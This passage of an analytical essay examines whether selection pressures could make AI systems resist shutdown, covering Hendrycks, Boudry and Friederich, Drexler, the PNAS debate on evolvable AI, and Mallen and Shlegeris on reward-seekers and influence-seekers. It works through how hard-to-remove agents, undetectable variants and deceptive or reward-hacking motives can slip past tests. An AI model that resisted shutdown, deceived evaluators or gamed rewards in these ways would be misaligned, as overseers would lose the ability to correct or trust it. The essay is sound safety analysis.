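The term E(w × Δz) measures transmission. Δz is the difference between the trait of an individual's descendants and its own. The term averages this difference over the population, giving more weight to individuals with more descendants. It is zero if descendants are exactly like their parents.

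Suppose 10 of 100 agents are hard to switch off. Let z be 1 for those ten and 0 for the other ninety, so the average of z is 0.10, the share of agents that are hard to switch off. On average, each of the ten leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 left by each of the others, counting a surviving agent as a copy of itself. Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01, so the relative fitness of the ten is 1.1 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.089.

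The covariance is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. Only the hard agents contribute to the average of w × z, which is 0.1 × 1.089 = 0.1089. The average of w is always 1 and the average of z is 0.10, so the covariance is 0.1089 − 0.10 = 0.0089. If copies are faithful, the share of hard agents therefore rises from 10% to about 10.9%.

That small change compounds. The ratio of hard agents to easy ones starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the hard agents become the majority after 24 generations.

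| Generation | Share of agents that are hard to switch off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 22.4% |
| 20 | 42.8% |
| 24 | 52.3% |
| 47 | 90.7% |

No agent in this example plans anything or even represents the possibility of being switched off. Reaching a majority takes decades with one generation a year, but only two years with one a month. Hendrycks considers generation length very important because he expects AI systems eventually to modify and replace one another within minutes.

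The transmission term shows how people could stop the process. Suppose engineers repair 5% of the copies of hard agents in each generation so that they become easy to switch off. Each hard agent now leaves 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 hard ones. Their share still grows until the population's average fitness reaches 1.045, which happens when hard agents make up 45% of the population. If the engineers repair 10% of the copies, each hard agent leaves only 0.99 hard ones, while each easy agent leaves 1.0 easy ones, so the trait slowly dies out. A modest but persistent effort can therefore overcome a small fitness advantage, provided the engineers know which agents to repair and their employer keeps paying them to do it.

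### Selection without planning in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built populations of language-model agents that evolve in this way. They criticized arguments about harmful AI evolution, including Hendrycks's, as largely abstract. Each population had 20 agents that answered arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

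In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units of currency. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) it wrote. The experimenters removed agents that went bankrupt. To replace each one, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when mistakes were expensive. In the market where writing was expensive, the agents wrote about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. The agents could not have schemed, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, gave them no feedback, and left them without any memory of earlier rounds.

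In a comparison group where the experimenters removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but it suggests that rewriting a prompt may tend to improve it even without selection, which would be a transmission effect in Price's sense.

The experiment included nothing like an off-switch, and the experimenters had set out to satisfy Lewontin's conditions, so it provides little evidence of how strong selection is in real markets. The fall in accuracy is more informative. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less, so selecting for brevity reduced accuracy even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Self-preservation could spread in the same way. Customers might pay for an assistant that remembers everything about their business and connects to all of their software, and those features would also make it very hard to replace.

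### Why cooperation would not protect people

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, and worker ants give up reproduction. Hendrycks reviews the usual explanations for altruism and argues that none of them would lead evolved AI systems to be kind to people.

Reciprocity means helping those who will return the favour, or helping in order to earn a good reputation. It benefits the helper only as long as the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will eventually be so much faster and more capable than people that involving us would just slow them down. They might well reciprocate with one another, just as humans cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens, which can do little for us.

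Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. A gene for helping can spread despite the loss to the helper, because relatives are likely to carry the same gene. This usually requires that the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceed the helper's loss. With a relatedness of one half, for instance, a gene for giving a sibling a benefit of 3 at a loss of 1 can spread, since half of 3 is 1.5. As relatedness approaches zero, no realistic benefit is large enough. Hendrycks reverses this condition in his paper but gives it correctly in his lecture slides, where he says that kin selection fails when the helper's loss is too high for the similarity. He adds that we are much more closely related to cows than to any AI system, and that this has not benefited cows much.

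Group selection favours traits that help a whole group to beat its rivals. It would protect people only if groups containing both people and AI systems did better than groups of AI systems alone. Hendrycks expects the AI-only groups to do better once people contribute nothing. He also points out that loyalty within a group often goes with brutality towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees.

In Gardner's account of the Price equation, kin selection and group selection are two ways of dividing the same covariance between trait and fitness, so Hendrycks's objections to them amount to one objection. Relatedness in this mathematics is a statistical measure of whether the individuals who receive help tend to carry the helper's trait. It does not depend on overall resemblance, so Hendrycks's remark about cows has little relevance. His conclusion mostly holds, because a person who receives help from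 an AI system does not normally carry the disposition that produced the help.

Reciprocity is an important exception, and it already works because people currently make the copies. If an AI system helps its user, and the user then recommends it or buys more of it, the help has spread the system's own information. Hendrycks agrees that reciprocity makes sense for as long as people can benefit AI systems, and according to the June survey, people would initially select cooperative ones. So his case against kindness concerns a later period, when AI systems run most of the economy and choose their own successors. The example of the agent that is hard to switch off does not depend on that later period and could describe office software today.

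### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had written a series of verbal arguments, when evolutionary biology and economics would both have supplied a formal model. He also asked why Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. The complaint is fair, because an argument that makes the danger a question of degree can't give a probability until someone estimates the degree.

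Cowen wanted a model to include two factors. One was that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that many people want ruthless assistants, since few try to hire ruthless employees. The other was that people can offer AI systems contracts, as employers do with workers whose effort is hard to observe.

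The example of the 100 agents supplies the arithmetic that Hendrycks left out, but its result follows from the figure of 1.1, which is an assumption. Gardner explains that the Price equation is an identity, so it is true of any population, and using it to predict anything requires a separate account of what determines fitness. Cowen was asking for that account, and the example doesn't provide it.

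Cowen's point about pleasing people can be added to the earlier figures. Suppose customers resent agents they can't easily switch off, and set up only 0.15 new ones per existing agent instead of 0.3. The fitness of the hard-to-remove agents is then 0.15 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.95, which is less than the easy agents' 1.0, so their numbers shrink. They would break even at 0.2 new agents per existing one. The trait spreads only if the removals it prevents outnumber the recommendations it loses. If customers like the quality that makes an agent hard to remove, such as its charm or its knowledge of their affairs, then selection for pleasing people also favors self-preservation, which counts against Cowen's argument.

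More serious models appeared in 2026. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each design receives. People therefore control fitness completely, which is about as favourable to Cowen as a model can be. Even so, fitness need not rise over time, because a system may design successors worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the designs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which will only ever reproduce itself exactly.

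However, the fittest designs are the ones people reward. If a system can gain resources both by being capable and by deceiving its evaluators, and the two advantages add together, selection increases both. An AI population that evolves to please people may therefore evolve partly to deceive them, as Hendrycks had suggested when he listed seeming useful separately from being useful. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove one opportunity for deception, though much of what people want from an assistant is hard to reduce to such tasks.

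*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a conclusion more in Cowen's favour. In its model, an agent sometimes has to choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. People reward one choice or the other, and only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. Suppose people reward completing the task 80% of the time and following the rule 20% of the time, and all copies face the same situation at once. An agent that always completes the task has the best chance of reward in any single round, but a population made up entirely of such agents dies out the first time people reward following the rule. The population that grows fastest in the long run is one where 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule.

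This usefully corrects the claim that weaker constraints always win, because people who insist on good conduct only occasionally can still eliminate agents that never show it. But the result assumes that making the wrong choice leaves an agent with no descendants, and companies rarely withdraw a profitable product after one lapse. Brennan and colleagues also find that later training which rewards only task completion can undo what the agents learned from people, and they stress that selection by people produces good behaviour only if people reward it.

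Contracts are a less promising remedy. In the standard theory, an employer who can't observe effort can still pay for results. A worker who doesn't mind risk can then take on all of it and will work as hard as the employer wants, while a more cautious worker will work somewhat less hard. Cowen remarks that if AI systems shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, which leads back to selection. The theory also assumes that there is something to pay an AI system with. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) assumes in its economic model that money cannot motivate one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it.

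An agent that has only inherited habits that make it hard to remove will not respond to a contract. A capable planner might, and rewarding it for accepting shutdown would be another way to raise the value of shutdown in the coffee calculation. But *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes contracts whose terms include the agent's tenure and how much of its memory it keeps. If the reward is continued operation, an agent that responds to incentives has one more reason to want to stay switched on.

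## The view that AI systems are bred by people, not left to natural selection

People still decide which AI systems to copy, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters far more than Hendrycks allows. *The Selfish Machine*, published in Philosophical Studies in 2025, presents their argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfish systems are the likely result. They compare developers to people who breed dogs or cattle and mostly choose docile animals. They do not address instrumental convergence, so even if they are right, a capable planner could still have a reason to resist shutdown.

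### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Very different processes satisfy Lewontin's conditions. To tell them apart, Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that biologists place each population in a "Darwinian space", an imaginary map whose dimensions are the features that make evolution more or less like the textbook case. In that case, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink at one another's expense without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they reproduce but don't mutate.

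Boudry and Friederich think AI development is at most a marginal case of natural selection. In animals and plants, new variation begins with copying errors, and a cell generally makes at most about one lasting error for every ten billion units of DNA it copies. Computers also copy files very accurately, but engineers change AI systems on purpose and can replace a whole design at once. Hendrycks does not say whether he expects variation in AI to come from errors or from design. Companies also borrow ideas from their competitors, whereas an animal inherits almost everything from its parents. According to *The Selfish Machine*, this borrowing mixes the lines of descent so much that natural selection "loses traction".

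The point about tangled descent is weaker than it looks, because a trait can still spread when borrowing makes it harder to say which system descends from which. Bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, and this makes them evolve faster. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes the same comparison and adds that a language model might work out what it needs in order to replicate, then find code that does it.

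Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to foresight. Engineers can use it both in deciding which variants to make and in deciding which to keep, and the choice of what to keep has the greater effect. Even if mutations are random, a breeder who keeps only the calm animals will end up with calm animals. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, and wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", whereas nature selects only for the good of the organism.

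### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually judge whether a population is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Cattle are domesticated because farmers choose which ones breed. Animals that escape and breed without human control are feral. House cats fall in between because most choose their own mates. By this test, commercial AI systems are fully domesticated. OpenAI developed GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed with other models.

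Domestication can make a species much less selfish, as many dog breeds show. Breeders wanted meek, obedient dogs, and owners often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding. These dogs, like a farmer's docile cattle, meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that AI systems evolve, but relies on what usually happens in the wild, where no one is choosing, to argue that they will become selfish. This is a fair criticism of his general claim that evolution produces selfish behaviour. It is weaker against his example of the agent that is hard to switch off, because there he explains why the trait would spread.

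They also distrust talk of selfish information when a person is doing the selecting. Breeders' liking for floppy ears is enough to explain why cocker spaniels have them, without saying that the dog's genes manipulate breeders. A charming chatbot is like the spaniel as long as its owner is glad to have it, but not once she wants to get rid of it and can't bring herself to do it.

A domesticated AI system can still be dangerous. An army could have complete control over how its AI systems reproduce and use that control to breed them for lethality, much as some people have bred dogs to fight.

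Dog breeders usually control reproduction and get the traits they want, but control does not guarantee those traits. The hospital in the earlier example decides which scheduling programs it keeps, so the programs pass the test for domestication. Yet no one there wants a program that is hard to remove. Such a program lasts because removing it is a nuisance and each manager leaves the job to the next. Darwin described a middle ground between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called "unconscious selection", in which people alter a breed by favouring some animals without planning to change it. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection only briefly, but it describes the hospital better than either dog breeding or natural selection in the wild.

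### Breeders with competitors

Hendrycks had considered the comparison with breeding in the appendix to his 2023 paper, where he argued that people's power to choose is "often highly constrained" because they have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company breeds an AI to beat its rivals, he saw no harm in calling the process natural selection, and on that view nearly all industrial AI development counts as natural selection. He added that people may notice a bad trait only after they have come to depend on the system, and compared this to the internet, which nobody can now switch off and redesign to be secure.

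This reply shows that breeders cannot choose freely, but it does not show what competition forces them to choose. If natural selection includes every decision a company makes to win customers, biology no longer gives a reason to expect selfishness, because the outcome depends on what customers will pay for and what the law allows.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation to show that competition can favour safety. Airlines know that passengers value safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated.

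Regulators deserve much of the credit in both industries, though some analysts think they went too far in nuclear power. These examples support the narrower conclusion that competition can favour safety when customers, courts and regulators recognise the danger and punish companies for it. A plane crash is hard to miss, but a company whose accounting agent is gradually becoming irreplaceable mostly notices that the agent does its job.

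Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. An engineer can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI has too many uses for a complete list. Engineers also don't fully understand how trained networks work. But Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made new varieties of potato poisonous. The potato example supports both sides, because farmers could stop planting the bad variety, but nobody had chosen the poison and they had to discover it by its effects.

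### What training selects

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, independently reached a similar view. He argues that evolution and machine learning select different things. He released the first version of his essay in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* and a substantially revised version in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*.

Evolution acts on whole organisms, and an animal that dies before reproducing passes nothing on, so every other ability it has developed alongside self-preservation. In machine learning, developers select parameters, network designs, training procedures and datasets according to how well the resulting system performs its tasks. A training step changes some weights to reduce an error, and no system dies in the process. Even a failed intermediate version provides information about which direction to try next.

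For the same reason, AI can accumulate knowledge even if no individual system lasts. In what Drexler calls fleet learning, many copies of a system work separately and all receive updates based on their combined experience. A company can start a copy for one job and end it afterwards without losing the accumulated knowledge, so no copy needs a drive to preserve itself.

Drexler accepts that AI systems might learn to try to survive, through reinforcement learning or by imitating people, but he thinks such tendencies depend on particular conditions and so are easier to correct than an animal's drives. He also accepts the argument for instrumental convergence, but only for systems that act on final goals. He emphasises the danger that developers will select systems that please people and succeed too well, as social media companies did with algorithms that hold attention and damage judgement.

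Drexler's account of training is convincing, but his list of what gets selected leaves out the market, where customers renew or cancel whole products. If a hospital keeps the scheduling program that is hardest to remove, the vendor has more money and more reason to develop that program further, even though no training objective included survival. Drexler's principle that "what selects determines what survives" applies to the hospital's choice as well as to the training run.

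*The Resource Frame* also places a heavier burden of proof on people who think intelligence itself makes AI dangerous. They must show that every sufficiently capable system will become a dangerous agent, while Drexler needs to show only that some designs avoid this. That is a fair demand of anyone who makes the universal claim. Hendrycks instead argues about which of the available designs will spread, and companies may not buy a safe design even if one exists.

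### Finding and discarding hard agents

The earlier example of 100 agents, ten of them hard to switch off, lets us calculate how careful breeders need to be. If nobody interferes, the agents that are hard to switch off make 1.1 copies for every 1.0 the others make, and become the majority after 24 generations.

Suppose developers test every agent in each generation and discard the hard ones they find before anybody copies them. If they find a fraction d, each hard agent leaves on average 1.1 × (1 − d) copies. This is less than 1.0 when d exceeds 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%. If developers find only 5%, hard agents still become the majority, but not until generation 50. Finding 20% cuts the hard agents' share from 10% to 3% in ten generations.

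Developers must find a larger share of the hard agents if they make mistakes or if those agents have a bigger advantage. If the developers also discard 5% of the easy agents by accident, they have to find 13.6% of the hard ones. If they make no such mistakes but hard agents leave 1.5 copies instead of 1.1, they have to find a third. Neither target is impossible, and the arithmetic so far supports Boudry and Friederich, because breeders can miss most of the hard agents in every generation and still stop them from spreading.

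But one undetectable variety is enough to change the result. Suppose developers find 20% of the ordinary hard agents in each generation, but their test always misses one of the original ten, and its copies inherit this trait.

| Generation | Hard agents the test can find | Hard agents the test misses | All hard agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 11 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 24 | 0.4% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
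| 48 | less than 0.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% |

The developers make real progress for eleven generations. After that, the total number of hard agents rises again, even as the developers' test finds fewer and fewer of them. The developers' work only delays the point at which hard agents become the majority, from generation 24 to generation 48.

*The Selfish Machine* discusses a related objection, that an intelligent AI might understand how people are selecting it and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this risks circularity, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require systems to become slightly more selfish and dominant over many generations without provoking an effective response from their designers. The undetectable variety avoids the circularity because it has no intentions and spreads only because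 of a gap in the test. But developers would have to leave the same gap open for 48 generations, and Boudry and Friederich could reasonably doubt that they would.

### Evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, gave a more pessimistic reading of the breeding comparison. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith. The paper defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. These correspond closely to domesticated and feral AI.

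They don't think a system has to match human intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals despite being far simpler than they are. An AI that copied itself efficiently would also need resources that people use, and would eventually divert some that people cannot do without.

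Müller and colleagues doubt that domesticated animals are a good guide to AI, because farmers selected traits, such as milk yield, that had little to do with how easily the animals could be controlled. AI developers mainly select for intelligence, and a more intelligent system may be better at deceiving its testers or getting round their restrictions. Selecting for intelligence would then gradually weaken the developers' control.

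Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs have improved only at chess, which doesn't help a program avoid being switched off. Developers now select systems for programming, planning and understanding people, all of which would help a system evade control. Müller and colleagues' argument also doesn't require a desire to escape, because control can weaken just from a system's behaviour becoming harder to check.

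Suppose that, in the example of the 100 agents, the test initially finds 20% of hard agents and none are undetectable. Suppose also that each generation is more capable than the last, and the detection rate falls each time by 5% of its current value. By generation 16, the test finds only 8.8% of hard agents, which is below the break-even rate, so they begin to spread even though their desires are no stronger than their ancestors'. Developers could prevent this by improving the test at the same pace, perhaps with help from the more capable systems. Müller and colleagues give a good reason to expect a race between testing and capability, but no reason to think testing must lose.

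They also argue that imperfect control selects for AI systems that evade it. Antibiotics kill vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. In the table, the developers' test likewise leaves the variety it misses to multiply.

The principle holds only if a resistant variant exists or appears in time. Boudry cites smallpox as the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated. Vaccination never reached everybody, yet the virus died out without evolving resistance to the vaccine. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it acts quickly on a population with few useful variants. That may be harder with AI, because a developer, or an AI system that rewrites its own code, can deliberately produce useful variants.

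### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues describe existing programs as examples of both scenarios. Engineers have bred solutions to difficult problems with genetic algorithms since the 1960s, and now use similar methods to improve models and their prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market was also a breeder scenario, because the experimenters chose which agents to copy.

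Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs. Nobody scores these programs. Parasites evolved in Tierra without anyone selecting for them, and so did other parasites that exploited the first ones. The programs run inside a closed simulated environment, so the experimenter still controls the machine.

The dispute concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-improving programming agents that Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests that version on programming tasks. The new agents may be better at programming, and so better at modifying agents. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are "edging closer" to an ecosystem.

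Boudry disagrees because people choose the tests. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine have to fix real software bugs and solve programming exercises, and their scores largely determine which of them modify themselves and leave descendants. None of them copies itself in the wild. Boudry borrows Claude's comparison of the Darwin Gödel Machine to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic.

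| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| How new variants arise | Random errors in copying | A language model rewrites an agent |
| What makes the copies | The programs themselves | A system that researchers run |
| What determines success | Competition for memory and processor time | Mostly scores on tests that people chose |

Boudry is right by the usual test for domestication. Researchers run the process and can stop it, and an agent that was good at surviving but bad at programming would not succeed. This is far from Tierra, but it also differs from growing corn because a Darwin Gödel Machine agent helps design the next generation. As the agents improve, the researchers understand less about how each new variant works and depend more on tests to reveal anything unwanted.

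### Many breeders and several stages

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think development looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology" once a company publishes a model's weights, because thousands of users and competitors can then copy and modify the model for their own purposes.

Boudry answers that domestication was never centralised, since thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs independently, often without thinking about it. He adds that breeders with many different aims are less likely to produce one dangerous type of AI, just as dog breeders produced both poodles and greyhounds.

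How reassuring this is depends on how AI systems move between breeders. Suppose half the agents belong to developers who discard 20% of the hard ones in each generation, and half to developers who discard none. If the agents mix freely, the average hard agent leaves 0.99 copies and the trait slowly declines. If each group of developers copies only its own agents, the group that discards none soon has mostly hard ones. The average across all developers can therefore look safe while the trait spreads among those who don't select against it. Breeders with different aims may also favour the same side effect. A bank, a games company and a hospital want very different agents, but each one's supplier earns more if the customer finds it difficult to leave.

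Selection also continues after the developer has made its choices. Müller and colleagues point out that a company might train a model to be docile and a platform might then favour whichever version holds people's attention or avoids its filters. Boudry accepts this but blames the people involved, arguing that tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive and that nobody needs blind evolution to explain it. He is right about who is responsible, and the remedy in such cases is to regulate the company. But human responsibility doesn't weaken the prediction that later users can bring back traits that the original developers tried to remove.

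### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry first published these objections online, including in a May 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He then condensed them into *Domesticated, Not Feral*, a commentary for PNAS, which had also published *Evolvable AI*. The commentary appeared in July alongside *Reply to Boudry*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*. By then all four agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how close it was and how much protection breeding offers in the meantime.

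Müller and colleagues wrote that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", meaning their outward behaviour, and that this leaves rare disasters undetected. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one task out of a million. If its developer tests it on 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that nothing will go wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks a day after release, it will do something dangerous about ten times a day.

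Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward behaviour, since for most of history they knew nothing about genes. That shows that breeding can work without understanding the underlying mechanism. But a company may deploy millions of identical copies of a model within days, so it has much less time to learn from the first harmful incident than a breeder with one dangerous puppy.

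They disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive behaviour, whether it comes from evolution or from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help the systems gain the ability to replicate. They add that some systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, though not because of evolution. Boudry thinks that models which appear to deceive are only continuing the kinds of stories people write. He says that deceivers in biology benefit, if only in the sense that their genes become more common, whereas a model in use gains nothing because its propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anybody.

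This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's earlier essay, which argued that deception lowers a model's fitness because laboratories respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour. If laboratories select against the deception they notice, then what a model passes on does depend on whether they notice it. Boudry could reply that laboratories catch nearly all of it. As evidence of progress, he cites the economist Will Rinehart's observation that models have been scoring better on tests of alignment, meaning how well they do what people want. Successful domestication would raise these scores, but the developers in the table also see better scores while the undetected variety takes over. Telling the two apart would require a test that the developers had not used to choose their models.

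Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible harm. Some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, so Müller and colleagues want policy to address that possibility now. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause deaths. He cites countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He accepts that a narrower rule might apply to irreversible catastrophes, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, a policy on which the two sides hardly differ.

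### If AI systems go feral

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people control how AI systems reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine*, they agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become a grave danger if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Such systems would probably come to resist being switched off. Somebody might set up this competition on purpose, as in the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's imaginary Robotic Park, where the military walls off a jungle and lets millions of robots fight over the factory that builds their successors.

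If AI systems escaped human control, natural selection would not necessarily take over. Boudry and Friederich expect that a highly intelligent AI would plan its own successors, and they count this as another reason to think that natural selection will matter less over time. Even if they are right, this is little reassurance for people. Dogs became gentle because their breeders wanted gentle dogs, but the traits of an AI's planned successors would depend on that AI's goals.

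Boudry now considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that people would find it very hard to eliminate them all, since each attempt would leave behind the ones best at hiding. But he expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been competing with antivirus software for decades, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and people would have obedient AI systems to help them hunt the feral ones. In a footnote he allows one exception, the several species of large animals that humans wiped out, but he attributes this to the animals being so much less intelligent. His confidence therefore depends on the feral systems never becoming much more capable than the people and AI systems hunting them.

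A commenter on Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still behave in many ways like the pets they descend from, and suggested that an escaped AI might likewise remain fairly docile. Boudry contrasts AI with the virus that causes COVID, whose ancestors had evolved in wild animals for a very long time. An escaped AI would have no such history, but it would keep the rest of its training, so it might already be good at writing software and finding its way around a computer network.

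The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the remedy is central human control over the reproduction of AI, and that this control "needs to be absolute and complete". In 2021, *Robot Evolution* had proposed similar control for robots that evolve. A single centre would build every new robot, limit how many it produced each day, test them before release, and have a switch to stop reproduction. This is practical for machines that need a factory but much harder for software, since anyone who has the file can copy it.

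In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a July letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators can't apply it until somebody specifies how to measure when a system has crossed from one to the other. They propose assessing whether the whole system around a model, and not just the model, has become able to evolve. The 9% in the example of the 100 agents is a threshold of this kind. To know whether they had met it, developers would have to know how many hard agents their test had missed.

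## The view that training selects motives by the behaviour they produce

Training shapes what a model tends to aim at before a company decides whether to release it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) apply the idea of selection to this earlier stage in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which they describe as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas. The essay is about cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. One pattern might make a model close every bracket it opens in a piece of code, and another might make it look for whatever action will earn the most reward. Training strengthens or weakens these patterns according to the behaviour they cause, so a model should end up with patterns whose behaviour led training to strengthen them.

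Some patterns amount to motives. Mallen and Shlegeris say that a model has a motive for an outcome if it tends to choose actions that it expects to lead to that outcome. This definition is a way of predicting behaviour, and it doesn't require the network to store a goal in a separate part.

### A coding agent and its reward

Mallen and Shlegeris's main example is a coding agent. In each training exercise the agent writes a program, and its reward is the number of tests the program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that estimates how good the answer is. They draw this as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The agent's actions affect the reward through the tests and the reward-model score. A higher reward gives the patterns behind those actions more influence over what the model does after release. That influence can have further effects, such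 as long-term power or, in their example, a large number of paperclips.

To use the graph, one asks what a motive would lead the agent to do and whether this would increase the motive's influence. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. The reward model gives up to ten points and slightly overvalues confident comments in the code.

| Motive | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
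|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program the user wants | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Pass every test | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Get a high reward | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Make paperclips after release | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Pass every test and impress the reward model | 10 | 9 | 19 |

The developers wanted the motive in the top row, but it earns the lowest reward. The three motives that earn 19 lead to the same program, so the reward does not favour any of them over the others. They could lead to very different behaviour after release, including different reactions to a plan to replace the model.

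Whether training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the agent wants to increase the reward recorded in a log file. If it can't edit the file, it has to earn the reward by writing a good program, and training strengthens the motive. An agent that can edit the file may do that instead, which doesn't strengthen the motive because training uses the original number.

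### Fitness-seekers

Mallen and Shlegeris call a model a fitness-seeker if it aims to have influence after release, or aims at a close cause of that influence. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker. Mallen's follow-up essay, *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026), compares several kinds, which would respond very differently to being replaced.

A reward-seeker cares about its reward for the current episode, the stretch of work that shares a single reward. If developers credibly offer it a large reward for doing something harmful, which Mallen calls an honest test, it will accept, even if it knows that they will then retrain or discard it. Being replaced after the episode doesn't reduce its reward. But if it regards a six-month deployment as one long episode, a shutdown in the third month would deprive it of the reward, and it would have the same reason to resist as the coffee robot.

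Some fitness-seekers might care only about how strongly training will reinforce their current action. They would have even less reason to resist, and Mallen thinks taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible.

An influence-seeker is more worrying. It wants to be the pattern that determines what the model does after release, and it will give up reward to achieve this. It would refuse the harmful offer in the honest test because accepting would expose it. Of all the fitness-seekers, it comes closest to valuing its own survival for its own sake. While people can remove it, it can usually preserve itself best by behaving well. Mallen expects that to change if it becomes able to disempower humanity with confidence, since nobody could remove it after that.

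However, an influence-seeker would protect a pattern rather than a particular set of weights. It might not object if developers replaced it with a successor trained from the old weights, as long as the pattern remained influential.

### Schemers

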